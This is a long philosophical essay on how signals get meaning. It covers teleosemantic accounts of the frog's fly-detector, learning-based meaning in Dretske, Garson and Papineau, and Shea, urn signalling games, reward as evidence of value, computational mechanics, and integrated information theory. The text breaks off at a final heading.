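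Artiga agrees that looking at the consumer solves the problem about stages, because patterns of light on the retina don't explain how catching something fed the frog. But he thinks the problem about properties remains, since being nutritious, being small enough and being free of poison all helped to cause the success. Other critics add that an infection in the fly or a crow standing nearby could have made the meal useless or fatal, so X might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan disagrees because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the eye can't have the function of signalling anything so specific. But the appearance of a fly is a sign of food only because most things that look like that are food, and if most flies are healthy, it is a sign of uninfected food too.

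Neander avoids the problem, because a frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutrition, infection or whether something belongs to the fly family. She also argues that her answer fits the science of vision, which generally holds that a visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper. Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, also proposes testing theories of meaning by their fit with science rather than by intuition, and argues that Millikan's theory does badly. Papineau replies that Neander wrongly assumes an unhelpful environment alone can't make a part of a healthy animal malfunction. Her answer also oddly implies that a frog could fill its stomach with lead pellets and its visual signals would have been true every time.

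Another approach is to explain why the fly's properties go together. In the frog's habitat, being small, dark and mobile often goes with being nutritious because flies are a natural kind whose members share all these properties. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that the signal is about the kind, so X means something like "there's a fly". This gives a principled reason to prefer "fly" to a list of the fly's properties. The argument is less convincing for a frog that eats flies, beetles and worms, which have much less in common. Artiga combines Martínez's idea with Millikan's and extends it to signals that aren't about natural kinds.

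The remaining option is to accept that X has no single meaning. Bergman (2021) argues that this is tolerable for frogs and needn't be true of human beliefs. In his later paper, he treats "speck" and "insect" as two standards that apply to the same signal. If a frog snaps at a pellet, the episode resembles its ancestors' successes in that a speck was passing, but differs in that the speck wasn't an insect, so X is correct by the first standard and incorrect by the second. He argues that this is harmless because the two meanings are compatible. It would be much worse if X might mean either "insect" or "no insect". Bergman had compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words like "tall", but he now thinks they are probably different phenomena.

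Artiga is reluctant to accept that a signal's content is indeterminate. His example is a group of neurons that guide a dragonfly towards its prey. Scientists might disagree about whether the neurons represent prey or a small target, but they don't usually conclude that the content is indeterminate. Artiga also rejects the suggestion that the neurons represent every candidate at once, since nobody thinks that a dragonfly represents a black, non-poisoned, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

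For the frog, Bergman's view seems the most plausible. Once we know all eight stages of his story, it is hard to see what more we could explain about the frog by deciding that X means "insect" rather than "speck". Human beliefs are different because they serve many desires. A woman who believes there is a fly on the window might act on that belief because she wants to add the fly to her collection or keep it off her lunch. A pellet would be useless for the collection, and whether the fly would nourish a frog is irrelevant to both desires. Papineau once thought the frog's signal was indeterminate for this sort of reason, but he later decided that specific functions could settle its meaning.

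Accepting some indeterminacy also doesn't commit anyone to Dennett's conclusion about our own thoughts. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, grants that it is often unclear exactly what selection favoured a part for, but says that the unclarity is "local, not holistic". She thinks that most of nature's purposes are determinate within fairly narrow limits. The frog example gives her some support, because the dispute over what X means is only about a few descriptions of one small object near the frog's tongue.

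Tyler Burge thinks it is a mistake to attribute meaning to such simple creatures' signals at all. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, even bacteria, and Burge argues that talk of representation adds nothing to explanations of what bacteria do. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept this and add a further requirement for representation. Schulte, for instance, requires a sensory system to have constancy mechanisms, such as those that let an animal perceive an object as the same size when it moves further away.

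### Thoughts about quarks

Frogs gained an advantage by detecting flies, but our ancestors can't have gained one by detecting quarks, because quarks are part of all ordinary matter and were equally present when our ancestors succeeded and when they failed. Future events and things that don't exist can't have affected our ancestors at all. Christopher Peacocke and others have argued that teleosemantics therefore can't explain how we think about such things. Neander's theory isn't meant to explain this, because it covers only sensory signals.

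Millikan replies that selection can favour a mechanism without having favoured each thing it produces. An octopus can produce a skin pattern that hides it on a patch of seabed unlike any its ancestors encountered. The pattern has a function because the mechanism that made it has the function of camouflaging the octopus, which requires this pattern in these surroundings. Similarly, selection may have favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When a child meets her aunt, the mechanism can acquire the function of recognising that face, although the aunt was born long after the mechanism evolved.

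Papineau can appeal to the way thoughts combine to explain how new thoughts get their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, a desire none of our ancestors had. If simpler beliefs and desires have meanings, so do the concepts they contain, and people can recombine those concepts into thoughts that nobody has had before. The encyclopedia notes that someone would still have to work out the details.

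Neither reply extends easily to quarks. The octopus's new pattern and the aunt's face are new instances of old tasks, but physicists didn't discover quarks by using an inherited ability to recognise particles. Recombination would help if we could build the concept of a quark from older concepts, such as "part" and "smaller than". But we would probably need "proton" as well, and that concept raises the same problem. Other theories that try to explain meaning in scientific terms haven't solved this problem either, even for carburettors. Most defenders of teleosemantics don't rely on evolution alone, and they allow learning to give signals new functions within a single lifetime.

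## Can learning give signals new meanings?

If a lever delivers food only while a light is on, a rat can learn to press it when the light comes on. Natural selection can't have favoured a brain signal for setting off these presses, because no rat's ancestors pressed levers for food. Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argues that this kind of learning gives a state inside the rat a meaning it didn't have before.

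### Dretske's account of learning

Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of a state could affect behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the problem with a man who goes to the kitchen because he believes he can get a drink there. His legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a biologist could trace those impulses without mentioning drinks. It is then unclear what difference it makes that the belief is about a drink.

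Dretske's solution is to distinguish what triggers a movement from what connected the trigger to it. Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever his house gets warm. The warmth is the triggering cause, because it bends a strip in the thermostat, which switches on the door's motor. The friend may have connected the thermostat to the door instead of the boiler to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. Dretske calls his reason for doing so a structuring cause. In a later paper, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he applies the distinction to computers. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming explain why the mouse controls the cursor.

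His account of the rat goes as follows.

1. A state of the rat's visual system, C, occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, but doesn't yet make the rat do anything with the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough rewards, C causes the rat to press.
4. Part of the reason why C, and not some other state, now causes pressing is that C indicates the light.
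5. C has therefore acquired the function of indicating the light, and it means that the light is on.

C's physical properties trigger each press, but C has that effect because of what it indicates. An engineer also connects a thermostat's strip to a boiler because of what the strip indicates, but that explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals. C can come to control the rat's paw without depending on anyone's beliefs.

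Dretske's account assumes that brains contain states like C, and that learning selectively connects them to movements. Lockery and Stich compared this with research on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons for different parts of the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron later produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The change occurred at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. This is close to the kind of learning Dretske needs, but the shock came whatever the slug did, whereas the rat's food depends on pressing the lever.

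To explain why C was so often active when the rat's presses brought food, we have to mention the light. A sceptic could reply that meaning still plays no part in the explanation, because such a connection strengthens when the right cells are active together, whatever they indicate, but this explains only a single strengthening.

In 1986, Dretske held that a state could have a definite meaning only if the animal could learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Suppose a rat learns to expect food from a light, then a tone, then a smell. If it uses one state for all of these and could always add more, the state can't be about a fixed list of stimuli, so it is presumably about the food. Frogs are a problem for this view because they snap at flies without having learned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the requirement would prevent built-in sensory systems from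 misrepresenting anything. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement and kept it only for meaning that explains behaviour. This was an improvement, because a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg seems to have made a mistake, whether or not it has ever learned anything.

### What has the animal learned about?

C indicates many things besides the light. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a cage in which one switch turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich says he has no idea how to decide which of these C has the function of indicating. He thinks the same problem arises outside the laboratory. When a dog's owner is drunk, he fumbles with the lock and then beats the dog, Fido, who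 has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state could be about the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

Dretske's own example was a bird that eats monarch butterflies, which usually taste foul, and learns to avoid them. The bird also avoids viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs but lack the foul-tasting substance. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account implies that the bird's state means "foul-tasting monarch", since the bird learned only from those butterflies. They find this implausible. If a light signalled food only sometimes, a rat would still press at every flash, and they think any good theory should say that the rat had learned about the light. But if the state means whatever sets it off, it means "monarch or viceroy" and the bird is never wrong.

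Lockery and Stich are right that Dretske needs more than indication here. But the rat's persistence isn't strong evidence against the narrower meaning. Vervet monkeys make many false alarms because looking up takes so little effort. Pressing a lever also takes little effort, so C could mean "pressing will bring food now" even if it is often false.

Stich also considers birds of one species that live right across an American state. At one end there are only monarchs, so a bird that learns there has an internal state that indicates monarchs. At the other end viceroys are common, and the same kind of internal state indicates only "monarch or viceroy". If a bird from the first end flies to the second and avoids a viceroy, it has made a mistake on Dretske's account, but a local bird that does the same hasn't, even if their brains are wired alike. This result will appeal to anyone who thinks history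 matters. However, viceroys become gradually more common from one end to the other, and Stich sees no principled place to say that the meaning changes.

### Selection inside the brain

Dretske relied on an intuitive notion of function. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, try to show that learning creates functions in the same way evolution does. They imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but nothing when it tries a blue one. Its brain then keeps the connection, or synapse, from the red-responding neuron and eliminates the one from the blue-responding neuron.

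Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving synapse has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding is what led the brain to keep it. Activity at the synapse also has a new meaning. It means that something edible is there on Millikan's approach, and that something red is there on Neander's. Learning therefore doesn't settle the dispute about the frog, but on either theory the rat has a representation it did not inherit.

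Many philosophers have thought that selection requires copying. Hearts make copies of themselves, in a sense, through offspring, but a synapse that survives doesn't make copies of itself. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury compares the survival of some synapses over others to a person considering two hypotheses and discarding one, which is sorting rather than selection. Garson and Papineau reply that requiring copying is arbitrary, and that it is enough for something to persist while its rivals disappear. They don't argue that synapses reproduce. One synapse may help a neuron form others, but that doesn't make the others copies of it, just as a second child isn't a copy of the first even if the mother had her because the first brought so much joy.

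One objection to their definition is that it is too broad. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but nobody thinks the function of hardness is to resist the waves. One difference is that the two synapses compete for control of the same neuron, and the brain keeps one because of what it did for the rat, whereas the pebbles don't compete for anything and their hardness does nothing for the beach.

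Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) puts less weight on the analogy with evolution. In the chapter *Functions for Representation*, he starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. For example, a mountain chickadee can return to food it has hidden from many starting points, however it hid the food. Such an outcome counts as a function, on Shea's view, if an appropriate process has also stabilised it, so that having produced the outcome in the past helps to explain why the animal produces it now. He identifies three such processes:

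- **Natural selection.** Chickadees that found their hidden food left more offspring.
- **Learning.** Finding food taught this chickadee to go back to its hiding places.
- **Survival.** The chickadee would have died without the food, and its habits would have died with it.

Any one of these would be enough, so a learned outcome can be a function without an evolutionary history of its own. Signals get their meaning from their part in producing the outcome. The chickadee's brain presumably contains states that correspond to the locations of its food, and the bird succeeds because it uses that correspondence. Shea excludes cases that are too simple, such as a ball that constantly shakes itself. It will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but it isn't responding to anything.

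Egan objects that Shea gets definite meanings only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. The chickadee illustrates her objection, because reaching the hiding place, recovering the seed and getting nourishment are all robust outcomes, and the same processes stabilised all three. Egan doesn't think the reliance on pragmatic considerations matters much, because she thinks talk of content helps explanation but isn't strictly necessary for it.

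### A game in which signals acquire meaning

A much simpler model lets us calculate how a signal gets its meaning. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later asked how simple a learning process could be and still produce a code. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), analysed this version:

1. A fair coin decides whether the world is in state 1 or state 2.
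2. The Sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B.
3. The Receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses act 1 or act 2.
4. Both players win if the act matches the state. Otherwise both lose.

The Sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The Receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball marked 1 and a ball marked 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, makes the move marked on it and puts it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, and after a loss they change nothing.

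At first the signals carry no information and the players win half the time. Suppose that they win the first round with signal A in state 1. The Sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B ball, so the chance of A is 2/3 in state 1 and still 1/2 in state 2. If the Sender now sends A, the probability of state 1 is

P(1|A) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7

Without the signal, the probability of state 1 would be 1/2. The information that A carries in favour of state 1 is the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Neither player has used signal B yet, but it now favours state 2 by about 0.26 bits because the Sender has become less likely to send it in state 1. The mutual information between signal and state, which is an average over all signals and states, is only about 0.02 bits.

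| Stage of learning | Sender's urn for state 1 | Sender's urn for state 2 | Chance of state 1, given A | Information in A for state 1 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 1/2 | 0 bits | 50% |
| One win, with A in state 1 | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 4/7 | 0.19 bits | 51% |
| Ten wins with A in state 1 and ten with B in state 2 | 11 A, 1 B | 1 A, 11 B | 11/12 | 0.87 bits | 85% |
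| Full convention (the limit) | Almost all A | Almost all B | 1 | 1 bit | 100% |

Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the proportion of rounds the players win approaches 100%. The hard part was ruling out "babbling", where the signals carry no information. Babbling players win half the time by luck, so they might keep adding balls without ever developing a code.

The proof uses a quantity, Q, which is the share of the Sender's balls that are A balls in the first urn times the share that are B balls in the second, minus the product of the other two shares. Q is zero if the signals carry no information, positive if A favours state 1 and negative if A favours state 2. Babbling is unstable because, as Argiento and colleagues showed, once Q is above or below zero, more play on average pushes it further from zero, until the players approach a full convention.

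The players are equally likely to end up using A for state 1 or for state 2. The rules, rewards and players are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on the luck of the draws. In this sense, the history of learning determines the meaning. But the urns also contain the result of that history. If someone filled new urns by hand to match the third row of the table, the players would go on in exactly the same way. The game therefore leaves open whether A's meaning depends on what happened in the past or on what is in the urns now.

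It does show how learning can make error possible. At the stage shown in the third row, the Sender will still occasionally send B in state 1. We can reasonably call that signal false, because the players' past wins with B came in state 2. In the first round the same move wouldn't have been false, since B didn't mean anything yet. There is no obvious round at which B starts to mean something, which is hard to reconcile with Dretske's claim that a state acquires its meaning "at the very moment" when what it indicates begins to explain behaviour.

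With more states, the players may never develop a perfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can settle permanently on codes in which one signal covers several states or several signals cover one state. Suppose there are three states and three signals, and the Sender uses A for states 1 and 2 but both B and C for state 3. The players then win only two thirds of the time. Here A does seem to mean "state 1 or state 2", because it has never distinguished the two. For the thermostat and the match, a meaning of this form was a sign that the theory had gone wrong.

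### Where do rewards come from?

The players can learn only because a rule determines when they win. Suppose the Sender instead sees objects that are red or blue and round or square, and still has only two signals. The signals will tend to become about colour if the players win when the Receiver's act matches the colour, and about shape if they win when it matches the shape. The Sender sees the same objects in both cases, so the reward helps determine what the signals are about.

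Learning can create new rewards, but only from old ones. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates this with a standard model called temporal-difference learning. The model gives each situation s a value, V(s), which estimates the reward to come. When the animal moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates an error

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and adds δ to V(s). Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with r = 1 and all values at zero. The error is 1, so the sound's value rises to 1. Next time the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and there is nothing more to learn. If a light now starts to come on before the sound, the error at the sound is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light becomes valuable too. The light gets its value from the sound and the sound gets its value from the cheese, but no earlier learning is needed to explain why cheese has r = 1.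 The mouse's body already treats it as a reward.

Dretske told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, and the signalling game partly supports him. No designer decided that signal A would mean state 1, and the designer might never find out that it did. But the players developed a code for the states only because somebody had decided that matching them would count as winning. People also choose the measure of error when they train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error.

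In animals, the obvious source is natural selection. Mice find cheese rewarding because earlier mice that sought out such food left more offspring. On Millikan's view, learned signals get their functions from the mechanism that produces them, so their purpose ultimately comes from evolution. The octopus's new skin patterns get their functions in the same way. Roloff defends this view against Garson and Papineau in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, and notes that Garson concedes it might be able to explain new functions.

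The two views seem to differ over cases where rewards mislead. Suppose an experimenter replaces a rat's food with a sweet liquid that contains no calories, and the rat learns to press a lever for it. If the rat's learned signal inherits the purpose of getting nourishment, the signal misleads the rat every time. But if the signal's function is to produce whatever effect led the brain to keep the synapse, its function is to produce a sweet taste, and it succeeds. Garson and Papineau require the effect to be useful, but the sweet taste is useless only by the standard of nourishment, which comes from evolution or from what the rat needs to stay alive. Shea's account allows the standard to come from what the rat needs to stay alive, because a rat that lived on sweetener would soon die and stop pressing the lever.

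### Is reward evidence about value?

De Font-Reaulx thinks philosophers and scientists have wrongly expected reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the animal is ultimately trying to get. If reward signals were both, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them, which researchers call wireheading. If rewards consisted instead in achieving our goals, such as proving a theorem, we would need to explain how we acquired those goals. The natural explanation is that we learned them, but learning requires something to aim at, which would itself need explaining.

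He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares this with vision. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, a sweet taste might lead someone to estimate that a doughnut is good, and reading that it contains 600 calories might lower the estimate. On this view, pressing a reward button would be like deliberately creating an optical illusion.

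John Wentworth and David Lorell defend a similar view in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can still learn about it, because treating the images as views of one object is the best way to summarise and predict them. Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in the same sense, to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarises the person's reward signals. If half the screen turned blue, we would conclude that the television was faulty. They suggest treating the rush from a drug the same way, as a fault in the signal rather than evidence about what we value.

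One reader of the essay objected that some people simply say they like the drug. Another pointed out that rats dislike very salty things until they are short of salt, and then seek them out. This could mean that the rats' values change, or that they always valued having the right amount of salt in their bodies. Someone replied under the essay that we should choose whichever description summarises the rewards better.

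This standard works well for occasional errors, but it has trouble with constant ones. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. He says its learning will not converge on the right values. But if all its rewards have come from sugar, the best summary of them is that it values sugar, so by Wentworth and Lorell's standard it hasn't made a mistake. The view that a signal means whatever it correlates with best has the same problem. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and treats it as a further question whether anything in the world makes an animal's estimates of value accurate.

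Evolution could give the sweet taste its meaning. If selection favoured the taste because it led animals to energy, then the taste of sweetener is misleading however often it occurs. This is compatible with the idea that brains use rewards as evidence, since evolution could explain what a reward signal means while de Font-Reaulx explains how the animal uses it. But it doesn't follow that people value whatever their reward signals evolved to track. Someone who chooses a diet drink because it has no calories isn't wrong about what she wants, even if its sweet taste is a false signal.

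## Does a system's present structure fix what its signals mean?

Urns filled by hand might give the signals in the signalling game the same meanings as urns filled by learning. If so, meaning depends on present structure, and history matters only because it produced that structure. A frog that formed by chance this morning would then have meaningful signals. Two groups of scientists have stated this view precisely enough to use it in calculations.

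### Meaning as a state of the receiver's model

Crutchfield (1992), in *Knowledge and Meaning ... Chaos and Complexity*, defined the meaning of a measurement by the structure of the model an observer has built. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, applied this definition to any receiver that uses a model to predict the next signals in a stream. Each state of the model is a set of expectations about future signals, and two histories lead to the same state if they justify the same predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that a model built this way is the smallest one that predicts as accurately as possible.

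A signal's meaning is the state to which it brings the receiver's model. Its degree of meaning is

Θ = −log₂ P(σ)

where P(σ) is the long-run probability of that state, σ. A signal therefore has more meaning, in this sense, if it leads to a rarer state.

Suppose a radiation detector sends a 1 when it registers a particle and a 0 when it doesn't, and needs one time step to recover after each 1, so it never sends two 1s in a row. The receiver's model needs two states. In state A, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely to come next. In state B, which follows every 1, the next signal must be a 0. The receiver can enter B only from A, and does so half the time, so B is half as common as A. A therefore has probability 2/3 and B has probability 1/3. A 1 leads to B, so its degree of meaning is −log₂(1/3), or about 1.585 bits. A 0 leads to A, so its degree of meaning is −log₂(2/3), or about 0.585 bits.

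| Receiver's state | Signal | Surprise (bits) | New state | Degree of meaning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (no signals yet) | 0 | 0.585 | A | 0.585 |
| Start (no signals yet) | 1 | 1.585 | B | 1.585 |
| A | 0 | 1 | A | 0.585 |
| A | 1 | 1 | B | 1.585 |
| B | 0 | 0 | A | 0.585 |
| B | 1 | Infinite | Start | 0 |

(Crutchfield and Jurgens give the same example with the 0s and 1s swapped.) Shannon's measure of surprise, −log₂ of the probability of the signal itself, can differ from the degree of meaning, as the table shows. In state B, a 0 carries no surprise, but the receiver still learns from it that a 1 is possible again. The difference is greatest for a fair coin. Each toss carries one bit of surprise, but the best model of the coin has only one state, with probability 1, so no toss means anything. For the detector, the average degree of meaning is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585, or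 about 0.918 bits. Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that this average always equals the amount of information about the past that the model stores.

The same signal can also have different meanings at different times. Suppose another source sends 1s only in runs of even length. After a 0, the first 1 means that another 1 must follow, while the second means that the run may end. The first 1 has a degree of meaning of 1.585 bits and the second 0.585 bits. A simple correlation between 1s and something else would not capture this, because the meaning of each 1 depends on the receiver's state when it arrives.

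### Signals that the model forbids

The last row of the table covers a signal that is impossible under the model, a second 1 in a row. Its probability is zero, so its surprise is infinite. The model has no state for interpreting it, so the receiver returns to the start state, as if it had received nothing. That state has probability 1 at the start, so the signal's degree of meaning is zero. Crutchfield and Jurgens conclude that a forbidden signal is meaningless, although infinitely informative in Shannon's sense.

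This is a strange way to treat error. Suppose the detector sends a 0, but static on the line turns it into a 1. The receiver moves to B and expects a 0. The detector then registers a particle and correctly sends a 1, which the model forbids. The false signal had 1.585 bits of meaning, and the true one had none. A receiver whose model allowed for static would handle this better because it would never treat two 1s in a row as impossible. But its model would then describe the detector and the line together, and would predict the static along with the detector's signals.

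Crutchfield and Jurgens also consider receivers with the wrong model. If the receiver in our example observed a source that alternates between 0 and 1, it would never receive a signal that its model forbids. But after every 0, it would assign a probability of 1/2 to a 1 that was certain. It would also assign each 1 a degree of meaning of 1.585 bits. The correct figure is 1 bit, because both states in the correct model of the alternating source have probability 1/2. The difference of 0.585 bits is one measure of how badly the receiver misinterprets the source.

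This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't require the receiver to have any particular history. Crutchfield and Jurgens set aside how the receiver got its model, and allow that it might have drawn one at random. But we can say that the model is wrong only after we have decided which source it is a model of. If someone moves the receiver from the detector to the alternating source, we have to decide whether its model is now wrong or is still a correct model of the detector, used in the wrong place. We face the same choice with Dennett's coin machine after its move to Panama.

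The definition also concerns only future signals. A 1 means that a 0 will follow, whether the 1 came from a radiation detector or from a nerve cell that has to rest after firing. *Falsification and future performance* (2011) gives a related definition based on what might have caused a measurement. It borrows from theories on which a sentence means the set of possible worlds where it is true. "That car is 10 years old" is true in some worlds where the car is red and some where it is blue, so colour is irrelevant to its meaning. A measuring device similarly sorts its possible inputs into categories, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each input once we know the output. But this definition brings back the disjunction problem, because the thermostat's high signal would then mean every condition that could have caused it, including the match.

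### Stimuli as triggers

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory to explain consciousness. They think the meaning of an experience is the same thing as how it feels, and that both consist of a structure of causes and effects inside the brain.

The theory builds this structure from a system's units, such as neurons. The current state of a group of units makes some earlier states of the system more likely to have been its cause, and some later states more likely to be its effect. If the group does this as a whole, in a way that its parts don't separately, then the group, its cause and its effect form a "distinction". Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the experience and its meaning. They depend only on how the units are connected and on their current state.

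Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, argue that a stimulus therefore doesn't bring a meaning into the brain. It triggers a state, and the brain's own connections supply the meaning. To illustrate this, they simulated two systems, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that can be on or off. Eight units copy the pattern on a row of eight sensors. Four detectors each look for certain patterns in a group of five neighbouring units, and a single unit at the top comes on when any detector does. The systems differ only in what their detectors look for:

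- **B1 looks for segments.** Its detectors respond to 01110, 01100 and 00110, which have two or three neighbouring units on in the middle.
- **B2 looks for "centred odd" patterns.** Its detectors respond to 01110 and 00100, which have an odd number of units on in the middle.

When the researchers presented a stimulus containing 01110, the units in the two systems settled into exactly the same states. On their theory, the stimulus still meant "segment" to B1 and "centred odd" to B2, because the two systems' detectors would have responded differently to other stimuli. Only B1's would have responded to 01100, and only B2's to 00100. Present structure therefore includes more than present activity. Someone who recorded every unit for this stimulus alone couldn't tell the two systems apart.

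Under the theory, B1 also has meanings when it receives no input. The researchers disconnected it from the sensors, switched every unit off and calculated part of its structure, because calculating all of it was infeasible even for 13 units. They found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. They compare this condition to dreaming, since a dream of a forest can feel like seeing one.

To separate perceiving from dreaming, they measure how far a stimulus brought about each part of the system's state. If p is the probability of that part's state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli, the "triggering coefficient" is

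t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

when p is at least q, and zero otherwise. It is 1 if the stimulus guaranteed the state and 0 if it made no difference. In one simulation, a stimulus containing a segment gave B1's top unit a coefficient of 0.83. That corresponds to raising the chance that the unit was on from about 44% to about 87%.

### Matching a system to its surroundings

If meanings come from inside a system, why do they have anything to do with the world? Mayner and colleagues answer with a quantity they call matching. They add up the distinctions and relations that a series of stimuli triggers, giving more weight to those with higher triggering coefficients and counting repeated ones only once. The total is high if the stimuli trigger structures that are rich and different from one another. Matching is the average amount by which the total for stimuli from a particular environment exceeds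 the total for random stimuli.

They tested this in two simulated environments, one producing mostly segments and the other mostly centred odd patterns. In 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 matched the first environment better than the second, and B2 did the reverse. The researchers had designed the detectors to suit these environments, so the result shows that the measure works as intended, not that brains in general come to match their surroundings.

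Some evidence also comes from brains. In earlier work that Mayner and colleagues cite, people's cortical activity was more varied when they watched a film than television static, and more varied when the film was in order than when it was scrambled. This fits Mayner and colleagues' theory, but also any theory on which brains respond more to the kinds of things they have learned about.

Evolution and learning contribute to matching by shaping the brain's connections, and animals whose connections suited their surroundings presumably did better. Tononi and his colleagues think that sleep also helps. During the day, the brain strengthens connections between cells that fire together, including some that do so by coincidence. During sleep it weakens connections again, and over many days and nights only those that reflect real regularities stay strong. Garson and Papineau would say that this sorting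 gives the surviving connections new functions, and so helps to fix what their activity means. For Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, the sorting is only how the present structure came about. They say that the environment is partly responsible for the meaning of an experience historically, but not "here and now".

In a further simulation, Mayner and colleagues exposed B1 to an environment that produced only segments two units long. Sometimes two of these overlapped and looked like a segment of three. They also tried pure noise, in which the same pattern occasionally appeared by chance. B1 responded just as it did to a genuine segment of three, so their theory implies that the pattern meant the same thing each time. They say that in the overlapping and random cases, the percept had nothing in the environment to refer to.

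The theory explains only what the percept means to B1, and it treats reference to something outside as a separate matter that meaning doesn't require. This makes it hard to see what B1 got wrong, though we might expect the case to count as an error. The theory may explain what it is like to see a segment, but we still need an account of reference to explain why a frog's signal is false when a pellet goes past.

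The theory also implies that many signals that seem meaningful have no meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that activity in digital computers means nothing, however well the computers perform, because they think the architecture can't support consciousness. They say the same about activity in the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that monitor blood pressure, because nobody feels it. But if a faulty sensor signaled high blood pressure in someone whose pressure was low, the body might lower it further and the person might faint. A natural explanation is that the signal was false, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether the person felt anything.

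### One structure, many subjects

A better proposal may be that a model is about whatever in the world shares its structure. Bertrand Russell took a similar view of knowledge in 1927, arguing that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that, if this were right, we would know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

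The two-state model of the detector shows why. A 0 leads from A to A and from B to A, and a 1 leads from A to B. We can give a brick and a spoon the same structure as A and B, because in mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. We define one relation that holds between the brick and itself and between the spoon and the brick, and another that holds between the brick and the spoon. We could do the same with any two objects, and with enough objects we could do it for any model. If sharing a structure were enough to make a model about something, the detector's model would be about the brick and the spoon.

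An obvious objection is that these relations aren't real, because nothing ever turns a brick into a spoon. Newman anticipated this and pointed out that anyone who objects this way is no longer relying on structure alone, because they have to say which relations count. This seems right, but it isn't a problem for someone willing to say that causal relations count. For example, the arrows in a receiver's model describe how real signals change its state.

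However, different things can have the same causal structure. If a weight of mass m hangs from a spring of stiffness k, with friction c, its displacement x from its resting position obeys the first equation below. The charge q in a simple electrical circuit with inductance L, resistance R and capacitance C obeys the second.

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0

With the right parameter values, an accurate model of a spring is also an accurate model of an electrical circuit. Nothing inside the model could make it about one and not the other.

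Integrated information theory escapes Newman's objection because it doesn't explain meaning by a match with anything outside the system. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi deny that even a match between two minds is enough for them to share meanings. They imagine two conscious systems that correspond perfectly because each state of the first triggers its own state in the second. But whenever the first thinks "gnat", the second thinks "tang". In their view, these meanings differ because each consists of its own distinctions and relations, regardless of its place among the system's other states. This view is consistent, but it leaves open what makes the first system's thought a thought about gnats.

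### A reasoner that expects the Game of Life

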